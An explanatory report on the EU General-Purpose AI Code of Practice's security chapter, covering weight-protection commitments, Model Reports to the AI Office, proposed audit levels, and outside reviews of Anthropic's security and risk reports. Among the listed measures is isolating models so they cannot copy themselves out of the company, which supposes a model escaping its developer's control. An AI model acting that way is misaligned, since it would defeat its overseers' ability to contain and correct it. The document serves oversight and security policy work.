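The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

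According to ASIS International's summary, signatories to the Code promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorized access or release. The duty ends when the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them. Serving a model to customers doesn't end the duty, so the Code is clearer than California's law about weights that people can use but not download.

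The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and must take account of what its models can do or soon will. Signatories then have to put protections in place to meet the goal. Among other things, they agree to:

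- keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights;
- raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
- approve each person and program with access, and review the approvals at least every six months;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights;
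- isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out of the company.

The registry is particularly useful, because it answers the question about which copies exist. FedRAMP never needs a complete answer to that question.

The Code gives companies a lot of discretion. Each signatory chooses its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it will protect the weights against, and can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Several measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate". Outside security reviews are for companies whose own expertise is inadequate, so a developer with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need one. Signing the Code commits a company to meeting its chosen goal, but isn't evidence that its protections work.

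The better evidence is in the Model Report that a signatory must give the EU's AI Office for each model. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the protections and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report on weights. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it, and must normally deliver it by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' claims about their weights in some detail. The public can read the Code and the list of signatories, but has no similar right to see the full reports.

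### Published audit summaries

An audit summary could give the public some of what the AI Office sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with deep access to a developer's private information examine the whole organization, including its information security and internal use of AI, and not only its public products. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, and higher levels give more confidence in an auditor's findings. Like FedRAMP's classes, these levels concern the quality of the evidence, but the evidence would also cover the research computers. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

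Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its early design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. It did not name the auditors or describe the suggestions. In the same report, it listed its SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other certifications, several of which required audits, and said that its program incorporated standards from NIST's SP 800-53. The report is more relevant than a FedRAMP listing because Anthropic was discussing the protection of its weights, but readers still can't tell what the auditors tested or found.

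METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives a detailed outside opinion on what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report says about AI that does AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument overlooked one way the risk could arise, and recommended improvements. METR's review doesn't cover the Risk Report's appendix on weight security, which is about two pages long.

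Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewer. The trust had not requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the trust requested a review and the reviewers were allowed to see the redacted caveats, they could tell the public whether those caveats matter without revealing them to thieves.
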